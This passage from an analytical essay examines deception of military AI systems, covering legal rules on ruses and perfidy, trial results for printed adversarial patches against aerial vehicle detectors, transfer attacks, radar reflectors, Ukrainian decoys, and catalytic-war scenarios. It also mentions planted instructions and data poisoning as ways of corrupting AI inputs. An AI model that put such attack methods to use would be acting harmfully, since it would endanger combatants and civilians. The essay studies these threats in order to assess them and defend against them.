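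Lin and colleagues explain why the difference matters with an example from communications. Alice sends Bob a message m over a noisy line and adds a checksum, a short number calculated from the message:

S = CRC(m)

Bob repeats the calculation on the message that arrives. If noise has changed the message, the result will almost certainly not match S, and Bob knows that something went wrong. But an eavesdropper called Eve can replace the message with m′ and attach CRC(m′), and Bob's check will then succeed. To stop Eve, Alice needs a code that also depends on a secret key k, which only Alice and Bob know:

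S = MAC(m, k)

Eve can still change the message but can't compute the matching code. The checksum works well against accidents, but making it more accurate would not help against Eve.

A decoy resembles Eve's altered message, since the enemy makes everything the radar checks agree. Alice can share a key with Bob because they are on the same side, and the owner of a navigation satellite can do the same with a friendly receiver. But an enemy missile shares no key with the radar looking for it, so the battery has to judge an echo by properties that the enemy can copy. A decoy is a security problem because the enemy intends to deceive, but authentication, one of the field's best tools, is useless against it. Other security tools, such as modelling what an attacker might do, still apply.

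The case for merging safety and security starts with what operators know during an incident. When missiles appear on the screen, nobody on duty can tell whether a fault or an enemy put them there. If safety engineers handle faults and security analysts handle attacks, neither group may take charge until someone finds the cause, which could take weeks.

The two kinds of work can also conflict. If engineers lower the battery's confidence threshold for firing so that it misses fewer real missiles, an enemy can set it off with a cruder counterfeit. Lin and colleagues give real examples. Training a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs, and publishing how a model works helps people fool it as well as repair it. Safety devices can also become targets, since an attacker who disables an emergency shutdown turns a minor fault into a serious one. Lin and colleagues, drawing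 on earlier work by Qi and colleagues, therefore want organisations to manage both kinds of risk together.

These are good reasons to give one person authority over both and to stop either group from changing a threshold without telling the other, but they are weaker reasons to drop the distinction. Aviation and nuclear power, which Qi and colleagues offer as models, often distinguish protection against accidents from protection against malicious acts. Staff who do not know why the missiles appeared need to consider both explanations, and they are more likely to do so if each has a name.

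### Ruses and perfidy

Writers on AI security generally assume that the attacker is doing something wrong. Lin and colleagues write of "malicious actors", and Puscas writes of a rogue actor. In war, however, the person who fools an AI system may be a soldier acting lawfully. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions permits ruses of war and lists as examples camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but customary law, which binds all states, also permits ruses. Puscas notes that a ruse is lawful only if it breaks no other rule of the law of armed conflict.

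The protocol prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means leading adversaries to believe that the law protects them, or requires them to protect someone else, with the intention of betraying that belief. A soldier commits perfidy by pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian in order to shoot an enemy. An inflatable tank is a lawful ruse because it imitates something the law allows the enemy to attack.

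The counterfeit missiles also imitate something the defender may lawfully attack, so they are not perfidious. The treaty also forbids armies to use a neutral country's flags, emblems or uniforms, but an echo that seems to come from a neutral country's direction is none of these. If the trick was illegal, it was because of what the deceiver expected the interceptors to hit. The principle of distinction forbids armies to direct attacks at civilians. Puscas thinks that tampering with the drone's data so that it strikes civilian buses would violate this principle, and painting the buses for the same purpose seems no different.

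The drafters of the 1977 rule against perfidy had no reason to consider adversarial patches. An army could put a pattern on a missile launcher that makes enemy software classify it as an ambulance, then drive it close and open fire. A person would see a launcher with an odd pattern on it and no red cross. Treating this as perfidy better fits the purpose of the rule, which is to let armies spare protected people without putting themselves in danger. Commanders set the software to spare ambulances because the law requires it, and the launcher gets close by exploiting their obedience. If launchers regularly passed as ambulances, commanders would stop relying on the label, and real ambulances would be at greater risk. The wording of the rule still leaves room for doubt, since one could argue that software has no trust to betray.

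In Kwik's example, a tank escapes attack because the enemy's software counts imaginary civilians nearby. The trick exploits the enemy's respect for civilians, but it probably falls outside the prohibition of perfidy as long as nobody uses it to kill, injure or capture anyone.

### Each side's duty of care

Under the protocol, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose methods that minimise civilian harm and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. These duties apply to an air-defence crew too, because "attack" includes violence in defence. "Feasible" means roughly what is practicable in the circumstances, and a crew can verify little in half a minute. But the duty also applies to people who had more time, such as the commander who decided months earlier that one radar and a half-minute window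 were enough. If a second radar was available, it is harder to say that the army did everything feasible.

If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the protocol requires the attacker to presume that they are. This makes overconfident software a legal problem as well as a technical one. An analyst who sees a blurred figure might hesitate, and the presumption would then protect that person. If the software labels the figure "combatant, 99 percent", the analyst may feel no doubt, and the presumption would not apply. An enemy who causes the software to give a false label with high confidence can therefore also remove that protection from the person in the image.

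The defending side must take precautions too, by trying to keep military targets away from densely populated areas and to protect the civilians under its control. This duty affects where an army may place decoys, because a dummy tank beside a school can draw fire onto the school. The duty only requires what is feasible, though, and decoys often have to stand where real equipment would.

These duties do not clearly cover a deceiver who draws fire onto somebody else's civilians. The strictest duties fall on the attacker, who at first sight is whoever fires. Kwik argues that this is sometimes wrong, and proposes that the attacker's legal responsibilities should pass to whoever uses a countermeasure, depending on the harm they could foresee. Someone who wears patterned glasses to stop a drone recognising them can foresee little harm to others, but an army that makes handbags look like rifles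 beside a busy market can foresee that shoppers will die. On this approach, the army would be attacking the shoppers, even though the enemy's system fires the shots.

Foreseeability is also the proposal's weak point. A deceiver seldom knows how the other side has trained its software, so the effect of a trick can be hard to predict. An army that uses patterns to hide its trucks from a classifier might not know that the system will then select the next most truck-like object, which could be a school bus. A strict reading of "foreseeable" would excuse nearly everyone who experiments with such patterns, while a loose one would make ordinary camouflage legally risky. The counterfeit missiles are an easier case, because the enemy chose their direction to draw the interceptors towards the neutral country.

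### Who answers for the deaths

The officer who approved the launch would probably not be criminally liable. The statute of the International Criminal Court makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, and an officer who honestly believed that the missiles were real did not intend to hit the town. Courts have long judged commanders by what they knew at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of the charge of devastating northern Norway without military need. Rendulic had wrongly expected a Soviet advance, but the judges held that he could honestly have thought the destruction necessary, given how the situation appeared to him at the time.

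A commander can be held responsible for crimes by subordinates that the commander should have prevented, but that rule does not apply either if the officer committed no crime. Prosecutors would have a better case against the person who planned the false echoes, provided they could prove that this person meant civilians to die. The statute covers someone who commits a crime through another person, even an innocent one, but has no express provision for committing a crime through a machine. The officer's approval might therefore help the prosecution, because the planner would have acted through a person. If the battery had fired without approval, prosecutors would have to argue that the enemy used it as a weapon, much as a saboteur might use a railway signal.

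A state is responsible, separately from any individual, for what its armed forces do, and it owes compensation when they break the law of armed conflict. But a mistaken attack does not necessarily break that law. If the crew and its commanders took every feasible precaution, the town's residents may have no claim under these rules against the state that fired the interceptor for the deaths it caused. They may have one against the state that sent the echoes, if that state can be identified. The neutral country could still complain that an interceptor came down on its territory, which raises different legal questions.

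Governments sometimes pay compensation without settling who was at fault. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those who died when the *Vincennes* shot down the Iranian airliner, without admitting legal liability. In that case, everyone knew which ship had fired and that no one had tricked it. After a successful deception, the interceptor's wreckage would identify the battery's owner, but the transmitter that sent the false echoes might leave no trace. Unless investigators had recordings of the raw echoes, the deceived state would have to ask the neutral country to accept without proof that its radar had shown false missiles.

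## How well deception works in trials and in war

Real recognition software can be harder to fool than the imaginary air-defence battery, which is simply assumed to accept the counterfeit missiles. The public experiments closest to a military drone's task test adversarial patches against software that finds vehicles in aerial images. When researchers paste a patch into an image digitally, the software often fails badly. When they print the patch, put it on a vehicle and film it from the air, the results range from a large drop in the software's confidence to no effect.

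### From the screen to the street

An object detector draws boxes around the things it finds in a picture and gives each box a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly it seems to contain an object. It reports only boxes that score above a threshold, often 0.5. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, attacked YOLOv3, a 2018 detector that they had trained to find cars from above. They had full access to the detector, so they could optimise each patch directly against its scores. They then pasted the patches into pictures of a side street and measured the average drop in score.

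Three optimised strips laid around a car lowered the detector's score for it by 85.51 percent on average, and an optimised patch on the roof lowered it by 72.59 percent. As a control, Woo and Lee pasted random patterns in the same places. Random strips lowered the score by 20.65 percent and a random roof patch by 29.06 percent, so part of the effect came from putting any unusual pattern there. The detector's accuracy also fell on a standard measure that counts both missed cars and false detections. The optimised strips cut it from 56 percent to about 7 percent, and random strips cut it to 27 percent.

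Printed patches need a different measure. On a computer, researchers can compare a picture with an exact copy that differs only in the patch. Outdoors, the light, the camera and the car all shift between one video and the next, so no frame has an exact twin. Woo and Lee therefore compare averages, using the objectness score ratio:

OSR = average score in frames with the printed patch ÷ average score in frames without it

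A ratio of 1 means the patch had no effect, and 0.2 means the score fell to a fifth of its usual value. On the side street, printed roof patches, which move with the car, gave ratios from 0.197 to 0.343. The strips, which had worked best on the screen, gave 0.429 for one car and 0.748 for another. Woo and Lee suggest that strips on the ground work only if they lie in the right position relative to the car and the road, which is easy to arrange in a picture but hard to keep constant outdoors.

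Woo and Lee's table credits these printed results to an earlier trial, which Du, Chen and colleagues described in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021). All eleven ratios are identical. The two papers therefore provide evidence from only one outdoor trial.

Du and colleagues used three real cars and filmed the side street from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. In the car park, the roof patch gave ratios of 0.208 for a blue car, 0.509 for a grey one and 0.746 for a white one. The attackers had great advantages, because they knew the detector completely and had optimised the patches on hundreds of earlier pictures of the same street and car park, taken from the same heights.

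A detector can still report a car when the ratio is low. If a car normally scores 0.9, a ratio of 0.746 lowers its score only to about 0.67, and the detector would still report it. A ratio of 0.197 lowers the score to about 0.18, well under the usual threshold. An army could also lower the threshold to catch more patched cars, but this would cause more false alarms.

Du and colleagues printed no random patterns, so their outdoor results can only be compared with controls from their digital tests. In digital pictures of the car park, a random pattern on the roof lowered scores by 51 percent. The printed, optimised patch lowered the grey car's score by 49 percent and the white car's by 25 percent, so a random sheet of paper might have done equally well. On the side street, printed strips around the white car lowered its score by 25 percent, against 22 percent for random digital strips. The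 printed roof patches there lowered scores by 66 to 80 percent, against 29 percent for a random digital pattern, so it is much less likely that any pattern would have had the same effect. This comparison is crude, but it suggests that most of the eleven outdoor results reflect a real attack and that three may not.

*Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also reports a successful physical attack. The patterns surround the target without covering it, and those made to fool one detector also fool others.

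### The Jeep in the desert

In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute that often works for the Pentagon, reported a very different result. They recorded 22 drone videos, mostly from about 120 metres up, of a Jeep driving around a property in the California desert, with printed patches about 1.2 metres square on its roof and others laid along its route. In digital tests, the larger patches had reduced one detector's accuracy from 45 percent to zero and another's from 71 percent to 2 percent. But the researchers found no frame in the desert footage in which a printed patch worked as intended.

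The researchers checked whether a printing mistake was to blame. When they photographed the patches close up with a phone, the detector reported many objects that were not there, so the patterns had survived printing. The patches probably failed because they were too small. One was 160 pixels wide and designed for satellite pictures in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, so it corresponded to a sheet 48 metres across. The printed version was about forty times smaller. In one digital example, shrinking the patch by about a tenth cancelled its effect.

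*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, describes what appears to be the same trial and reports a small effect. With the drone at about 30 metres, patches made the software mark the Jeep as two objects. Higher up, the effect disappeared because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The two accounts are compatible if the patches disturbed the detector at close range but failed at their purpose, which was to hide the Jeep from it.

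Several differences could explain why Du and colleagues succeeded where the RAND team failed. Du's team filmed from a lower height and at places the patches had been made for. They optimised their patches to lower the detection score of the car itself, whereas the RAND patches worked mainly by creating false detections that drew attention from other objects. That method is awkward for a patch on the vehicle's own roof. Du's team also varied the patch's size and brightness during optimisation to prepare it for outdoor use, while the RAND team varied the size for only some of its patches.

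Hartnett and colleagues concluded that patches pose no serious threat to overhead detection with the models and methods of the time, but that conclusion is too strong given their own caveats. They trained each detector for eight hours or less, did not explore the settings systematically, and judged some results by eye. One detector found almost nothing in overhead pictures even without a patch. The trial does show that a patch that works on screen can fail when printed and used in the field, even if the team that made it has technical skill and full knowledge of the software.

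### Twenty-one failures on model cars

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, tried to anticipate such failures. They restricted their decals from the start to colours their printer could reproduce, a size that would fit on a vehicle and detail a camera could record from altitude. They then tested the decals on simulated vehicles under thirteen conditions, each with a control decal of the same size. Some conditions used object detectors, which draw boxes around objects, and others used segmentation models, which label every pixel.

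The decals made a vehicle disappear from the four detectors in 3 to 7 percent of cases, but the controls alone accounted for between half and nine-tenths of that. With the controls' share subtracted, the decals raised no detector's failure rate by more than 2.6 percentage points, although they had been optimised partly against one of the four. The net effect on segmentation models ranged from close to zero for some to almost 60 points for one.

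For the physical test, Shrestha and colleagues printed one decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs, each pair showing a vehicle with and without the decal. In 21 pairs, the camera's distance, scaled up, matched the altitudes in the simulation. The detector found the vehicle in every photograph in those 21 pairs, with or without the decal.

A run of failures sets an upper limit on how well the decal can work. If its true success rate is p, the chance that it fails 21 times in a row is (1 − p)^21. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives

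(1 − p)^21 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.133.

Success rates above 13.3 percent are therefore hard to reconcile with the result. But the simulation had predicted a rate of 12.1 percent, and a decal with that success rate would fail 21 times in a row about 7 percent of the time, so the test was too small to show that printing had weakened the decal. To bring the upper limit below 5 percent, the researchers would have needed 59 failures in a row.

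Even the limit of 0.133 may be too low. The formula treats the 21 pairs as independent, but they came from only seven poses. If results for the same pose tend to match, the test is closer to seven trials, and seven failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 35 percent. The decal also worked once, in one of the closest photographs, which the researchers left out of the calculation because it corresponded to a lower altitude than any in the simulation. They warn against applying the limit to full-size vehicles outdoors.

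| Trial | What the researchers did | Control pattern | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woo and Lee, digital | Pasted patches into street pictures, with full access to the detector | Random patterns | Score fell 85.51% with the best patch, 20.65% with its control |
| Du and colleagues, printed | Filmed three cars from 40 and 60 metres, with full access | None | Score fell by 25% to 80% |
| Hartnett and colleagues, printed | Filmed a Jeep, mostly from about 120 metres | None | No frame in which a patch worked as intended |
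| Shrestha and colleagues, simulated | Tested decals under thirteen conditions | Same-size decals | Net effect up to 2.6 points on detectors, almost 60 on one segmentation model |
| Shrestha and colleagues, printed | Photographed two model vehicles | None in the main count | 0 successes in 21 pairs, so at most 13.3% |

### What the attacker knows, and from how far away

An enemy will seldom have the full access that these researchers gave themselves. Zhang and colleagues measured how much limited access weakens an attack, using a simple classifier that got 73 percent of a set of small photographs right. An attacker who knew everything about the classifier reduced its accuracy to 8 percent. A second attacker had neither the classifier nor its training data, and guessed its design wrongly. This attacker built a substitute, altered pictures to fool it, and used the same pictures on the real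 classifier. The real classifier's accuracy fell to 18 percent, so the lack of access weakened the attack by only ten percentage points. Blurring the substitute's training pictures weakened it by two more.

That experiment was purely digital and allowed changes anywhere in the image. The results for the decals made by Shrestha and colleagues are less encouraging for an attacker. The researchers optimised the decals against two models and tested them on the rest, where the results ranged from almost nothing to the large effect on one segmentation model. An army that painted such a pattern on its trucks without knowing which model the enemy uses could not be sure it would work, and might never find out whether it had.

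Knowing the exact picture helps an attacker more than anything else. Shrestha and colleagues optimised a separate printable decal for each of 24 simulated frames, and every decal succeeded on its own frame. A single decal that had to work for every vehicle, height and position succeeded on 10 of the 24. In war nobody can know in advance exactly which frame the camera will record, so the tailored decals measure how vulnerable the model is, not what an enemy could do to it.

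Patches work much less well when the camera is farther away or off to the side. In simulated views from almost directly overhead, one segmentation model missed the vehicle in 69 percent of cases from 19 to 30 metres up, but in only 4 percent from 50 to 63 metres. Across all heights, the patch's success rate was 29 percent when the camera looked nearly straight down and zero when it looked from more than 60 degrees to the side. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch might have to be as large as a football field to work at real military surveillance distances. A patch that size could cover a stationary target but could not be carried on a truck.

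A small attack drone comes close enough for a patch to matter, but perhaps only briefly. At 30 metres a second, it crosses the last 30 metres in one second, and it may already have locked on to its target by then.

Video gives the defender's software many chances to identify a vehicle despite its patch. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even if a patch fooled the software in 99 percent of frames, the software would identify the vehicle correctly about once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. That holds only if the correct identifications are spread evenly through the video. A patch that works only from some directions could hide a truck for a whole minute, which might be long enough for it to reach cover, and then reveal it for several seconds.

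Attempts to fool detectors that use radar images had similarly mixed results. In a computer simulation, Zhang and colleagues placed small metal reflectors on vehicles, and a detector's accuracy fell from 57 percent to 32 percent. Reflectors scattered at random around the scene had no effect. When the researchers retrained the detector on vehicles with reflectors, its accuracy recovered to 56 percent. The reflectors also show up as bright spots, so they might draw people's attention to the vehicles.

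Digital tests measure worst-case error over every altered scene an attacker can draw, while outdoor tests include only those an enemy can produce with a printer and a vehicle and show to a distant camera. Digital results therefore overstate the danger from patches. None of these experiments tested decoys, so they leave open whether a dummy launcher or a counterfeit echo would fool a military classifier. Zhang and colleagues studied only hiding and left fabrication for later work. Decoys also differ from patches in that they do not depend on a delicate pattern that disappears at 60 metres.

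### Decoys in Ukraine

Russia has mixed unarmed decoys into its drone raids on Ukraine since 2024. Maurin, who worked in a command post during the fighting at Pokrovsk and later founded the decoy company Fog Defence, described them in War on the Rocks in October 2026. The foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya both carry a Luneburg lens, which makes a small object return a strong radar echo, so defenders treat them much like armed Shahed drones. According to press reports he cites, decoys have made up half of the drones in a raid.

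The relative costs can favour either side. A Russian decoy costs less than $10,000, and a Western interceptor missile costs between several hundred thousand dollars and several million. If Ukraine fires a $500,000 missile at a $10,000 decoy, it spends fifty times as much as Russia did. If it uses one of its own Sting interceptor drones, which cost about $2,500, Russia spends four times as much as Ukraine. This helps explain why Ukraine developed cheap interceptors. Ukraine has also built its own long-range decoy, the Spectr, to exhaust Russian air defences.

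None of this establishes that the decoys have deceived any software. A battery may have good reason to fire at a target that it correctly rates as 50 percent likely to be a real drone, and its crew may know that half of such shots will hit foam. An interceptor wasted on a decoy is evidence that the software was deceived only if the software rated the decoy as more likely to be real than the evidence justified. Checking this would require the scores that the system assigned during the raid, which Ukraine has no reason to publish.

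Maurin acknowledges this gap and calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result", because outsiders cannot see the classifiers' outputs. The admission is somewhat more credible because a company that sells decoys would benefit from claiming more. Maurin also expects any advantage to be brief. A classifier might accept a new imitation at first, but it would learn to reject it once its owners had confirmed examples to train it on, as the RAND detector did with the reflectors.

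Maurin did observe the deception of people. In January 2025, Ukrainian commanders did not know who held a trench near Pokrovsk. Maurin, who knew that Russian troops were listening, radioed for help and pretended to be in the trench. Two minutes later, a drone's heat camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker to check, with an unarmed third person who seemed to be a prisoner. This revealed that the Russians held the position. As far as the account shows, no software took part in the Russian decision.

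A larger example is Operation Vivaldi in September 2026, in which Ukraine's Third Army Corps retook the settlement of Nove. A special unit created false signatures to mislead the Russians about the battlefield, and the corps commander, Andriy Biletsky, called deception a key factor in the success. Ukrainian forces also struck Russian drone crews and, by their own count, disrupted or suppressed about 20,000 drones with electronic warfare. The evidence comes from the winning commanders, and it doesn't show how much the deception contributed, or how much of it worked on software and how much on officers.

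Decoys are harder to justify on cost when used on the ground. Maurin puts the price of a good inflatable armoured vehicle at $10,000 to $100,000, and that of a mass-produced attack drone at about $400 without its explosive and special sensor. Drawing one drone onto such a dummy loses money, so the dummy is worth its cost only if it protects something more valuable, such as a real vehicle or a route that troops are about to use.

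Ukraine's use of American MALD decoys since 2023 leaves the same uncertainty. It is evidence that an air force considers imitation worth paying for, but it doesn't show how Russian software classified the decoys. The wartime record therefore contains many decoys and some confirmed deceptions of people, but no public case in which investigators established that an enemy fooled a military classifier.

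### Two failures with no known deceiver

Reporting on AI in the 2026 Iran war has dealt more with speed and mistakes than with deception. The Bloomberg article that NDTV carried discusses American targeting at length without mentioning an Iranian decoy or false signal. This omission is only weak evidence that Iran used none, because an army that bombs a decoy may not realize it and has good reason to keep quiet if it does.

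In the spring of 2026, during the war, a false American intelligence report nearly led to an operation against a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The report warned that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning the operation, as Lillis and Cohen revealed for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026).

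According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. It is not clear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

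The second use of AI probably made the first error harder to notice. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the report was formatted like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate. Military aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were preparing when officials looked more closely, discovered that AI had supplied the report's contents, and stopped the operation. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before.

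None of these accounts mentions anyone trying to deceive the chatbot or the analyst. The competent-observer test also points to malfunction, since the officials who checked the underlying intelligence could see that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong. If an enemy had planted a false manifest or staged a radio message, those officials would have found the false claim in the intelligence itself. BOL News' *AI-generated false report puts Chinese ship in U.S. crosshairs* notes that it is still unclear what the ship was carrying, so an outsider can't check how far the original intelligence was right.

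The other case is the strike on the girls' school in Minab. NDTV reports that the school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and that the Pentagon announced an investigation. AI's role is less certain here than in the ship case. Some media accounts blame over-reliance on AI, but the Bloomberg article does not link the strike to AI. None of the explanations reported so far involves deception.

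If the main cause was outdated intelligence, which media accounts also cite, the strike resembles a deception in one respect. A targeting system whose database still lists a building as military has a false belief about it, and would presumably leave the building alone if the entry were correct. The correct-belief test therefore gives the same result as for an inflatable tank. Unlike a decoy, however, the old record was probably true when somebody entered it, and nobody kept it in order to mislead. According to NDTV, some targeting experts hope that automatic comparison with public sources such as Google Maps could flag such entries for a person to review. This could expose a stale entry, but it would not help against counterfeit echoes, which appear on no map.

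### Telling deception from error afterwards

The ship case was easy to diagnose because the intelligence was readable text, the error came to light within the same operation, and the analyst was available to explain what had happened. Investigators may have far less to work with when the input is a radar echo or a few seconds of drone video.

Investigators never learn of many deceptions. If a pattern hides a truck from a drone, the software reports nothing, nobody fires, and there is no incident to explain. Public examples will therefore tend to involve false targets that drew fire, even if hiding is more common. Zhang and colleagues, drawing on the contest between radar and jamming in the Second World War, divide the response to an attack on AI into stages. They expect a military to need days or weeks to develop a countermeasure and, if it is software, hours to install it. They don't estimate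 how long it takes to notice the attack, because that depends on luck, how often people check the software's work, and statistical alarms.

After an incident, the physical evidence is often in pieces or on enemy territory. A bomb that hits an inflatable launcher leaves scraps that the enemy can remove before a satellite passes, and a deceptive transmitter can leave no physical trace. The deceived side may also have reasons to prefer one explanation. Blaming an enemy trick could spare a commander from being accused of negligence, but admitting that it was deceived would tell the enemy that the trick worked.

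Suspicious timing helps, but only if investigators know how common accidents are. The odds that a false alarm was a deception are

odds(deception : accident) = [P(details | deception) ÷ P(details | accident)] × [rate of successful deceptions ÷ rate of accidents].

Suppose the imaginary battery has a convincing false missile alarm by accident one night in 1,000, and through enemy deception one night in 10,000. From those rates alone, an accident is ten times more likely. But the echoes came from the direction of a neutral country at the worst possible moment. Perhaps one accident in 100 would look like that, whereas an enemy who wanted a wider war would arrange it every time. Those details are therefore 100 times more likely under deception, which makes the overall odds ten to one in favour of deception.

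The answer depends heavily on how often the enemy succeeds, which nobody knows. If it is only once in 100,000 nights, the same details leave the odds even. Investigators can also mislead themselves by deciding which details are suspicious after seeing them, since almost any accident has some feature that would have suited somebody. An enemy who understands the calculation could time the deception for an unremarkable night in bad weather.

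An army can at least record the accident rate. Investigators can apply the no-opponent test only if the army has kept logs from ordinary nights, including false alarms that an officer dismissed, and not just data saved after a disaster.

The most useful record of the incident itself is the raw sensor data, saved before any software interprets them. Investigators can replay the data through the exact software version and settings used at the time to see whether the system makes the same error. If it does not, a hardware fault or some other input becomes more likely. If it does, they can apply the competent-observer test to the recording. When the operator notices a strange pattern on a truck, investigators can cover the pattern and check whether the classifier then detects the truck. When the operator is fooled too, the cause could still be a natural echo rather than a decoy.

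Investigators may be unable to replay an incident a month later if engineers have updated the classifier without keeping a copy of the old version. They need more than the final label, because "missile, 95 percent" could result from a decoy, a software error or a flock of birds. They also need a record of what the officer's screen showed and when each piece of information appeared, since an officer who never saw a doubtful second reading could not have acted on it.

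For a chatbot, investigators need other records: the question, the documents it retrieved, its answer, and every version of the report that people built on that answer. With these, they could trace a false statement to its source. If the claim about nuclear components appears in none of the retrieved documents, the chatbot made it up. If it appears in an intercepted message, somebody may have planted it. If it appears as a command to the chatbot, the case is one of planted instructions. For a database entry like the one suspected in the Minab strike, investigators need to know who entered it, on what evidence, and when somebody last checked it.

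Even a complete recording from one sensor cannot be used to tell a perfect decoy from a real target. Other evidence is needed, such as data from a second sensor with a different view, recordings of all radio signals in the area, a photograph of the site taken the next morning, or captured equipment. Sometimes the only proof is in the deceiver's own files. Historians can describe the inflatable tanks in England in detail because the Allies kept records of the operation and released them decades later.

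## How deceiving one system could lead to a catastrophe

Armies usually deceive each other for limited ends. Russia sends foam drones over Ukraine to use up interceptors, and a crew covers its truck with a printed pattern to help it survive the day. Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* describes a larger example from 2022, when Ukraine publicised an offensive it did not intend to carry out. Russia moved forces to meet it, and Ukrainian troops attacked in the opposite direction. Even then, Ukraine's aim was to win ground. Few opponents would want a catastrophe, meaning here a general war or the use of nuclear weapons, because they would suffer too. This is the main objection to the idea that enemy deception could cause one.

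The objection fails if the deceiver can cause a disaster without wanting to, if a third party wants a war that it expects to stay out of, or if an attacker has already decided on war and uses deception to win quickly.

### A local trick with wider effects

Deceivers seldom know where their false data will go next. Bresnick and Probasco warn that a military that poisons an opponent's data just to fool a targeting system may unintentionally cause economic losses, civilian harm or escalation. The same reasoning applies to a false radar echo that several systems receive at once.

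The danger is greatest where conventional and nuclear forces share equipment. James Johnson, who studies nuclear strategy, points out in the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* that early-warning satellites, surveillance and missile defences increasingly serve both.

Suppose a state sends ten bombers to destroy an airbase and surrounds them with ninety decoys, so that the defenders waste missiles on the decoys. The defenders' software counts a hundred bombers. But the airbase lies on the way to the forests where the defenders keep their mobile nuclear launchers, and the same radar feeds the nuclear command. Ten bombers would have looked like a raid, but a hundred look like an attempt to destroy the launchers, so the defenders' leaders may decide to fire their nuclear missiles before they lose them. *How Might Artificial Intelligence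 Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes this "use it or lose it" pressure, drawing on three workshops that the research institute RAND held with nuclear and AI experts in 2017.

In this example, the attackers intended the decoys and the raid, the defenders intended to save their nuclear forces, and nobody intended a nuclear war. "Enemy deception" explains why the software counted a hundred bombers, but using that name for the whole event wrongly suggests that the enemy got what it wanted. A scheme that sorts risks by whether someone intended the outcome has to classify the false count as deliberate and the war as an accident.

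The attackers might still deserve blame for recklessness. They could have foreseen the danger if they had known that the radar also served the nuclear command, but states tend to keep such arrangements secret.

### A third party that wants two others to fight

A catalytic war is a war between two states set off by a third party. During the Cold War, according to Johnson, strategists mainly feared that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately draw the United States and the Soviet Union into a nuclear exchange. No catalytic nuclear war has happened. Johnson's book on AI and nuclear weapons, which the Arms Control Association reviewed, extends the idea to states without nuclear weapons and to non-state groups, which might use AI to start a nuclear war between others.

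Here the third party intends both the deception and the war, while the two states intend only to defend themselves. Johnson sketches three fictional versions. In the first, a group deceives two rival states at once, so that each blames the other. In the second, someone floods the internet with false satellite images of one state's nuclear launchers on the move, and its rival strikes first. In the third, a state hires hackers to make a fake video of a rival's generals planning an attack, then leaks it into the intended victim's AI-assisted intelligence system. The third version comes closest to enemy deception as defined here, because the deception enters through material that the AI system analyses. The other two could work by fooling only people.

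In all three versions, the third party only has to succeed once, because after one state has struck, the other is under real attack and does not have to be deceived into retaliating.

There was a partial precedent in 2016, when a website called AWD News published a crude false report that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter with a thinly veiled nuclear threat, and the Israeli defence ministry then publicly denied the report. But no AI system had passed the report to the minister, and the denial was enough to end the matter.

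The main weakness of the catalytic route is that few actors would want to start a nuclear war between two large states. Such a war would damage trade, harvests and perhaps the instigator's own cities. A group that does not care about surviving might accept that, but such groups are rare and usually lack the means. A government is more likely to want two rivals to weaken each other in a short conventional war. If that war then became nuclear, the government would not have intended that, so the catastrophe would again be partly an accident. The enemy in the imaginary air-defence battery example had a more believable motive, since it was already fighting and wanted the neutral country as an ally.

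In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads American special operations forces, warned that deception with AI made a large conflict more likely (Tucker, 2026, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*). According to RBC-Ukraine's *Військові США більше не знають, чому вірити*, a Ukrainian summary of that report, Bradley said that AI hoaxes had reached even his command's headquarters. Counterintelligence officials added that people can now forge any digital trace, which casts doubt on every source. Bradley's main concern for the future was that enemy AI agents would quietly change records inside military databases, which would be intrusion rather than deception through the senses. His warning is good evidence that people are attempting AI-assisted deception, but RBC-Ukraine's account includes no case in which a false input led anyone to use force.

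Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect third parties to become better at such deception if AI matches people at most cognitive tasks. Leaders in a crisis would then have little time to check huge streams of AI-generated data.

### A real attack that looks harmless

An attacker can also use deception to hide a real attack. Geist and Lohn imagine an enemy who finds a pattern of launches and trajectories that an AI adviser would classify as safe even as missiles approached. Their report assumes a flight time of ten minutes for one submarine-launched missile. If the software classified such a missile as harmless for the first six minutes, the defender's leaders would have four minutes to learn what was happening and choose a response.

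In this case the attacker intends both the deception and the attack, and hopes there will be no response. The defenders intend to respond only to a real attack, and this attack is real. But neither side intends the response to be chosen in four minutes, and such a response might be far larger than the attack or aimed at the wrong country.

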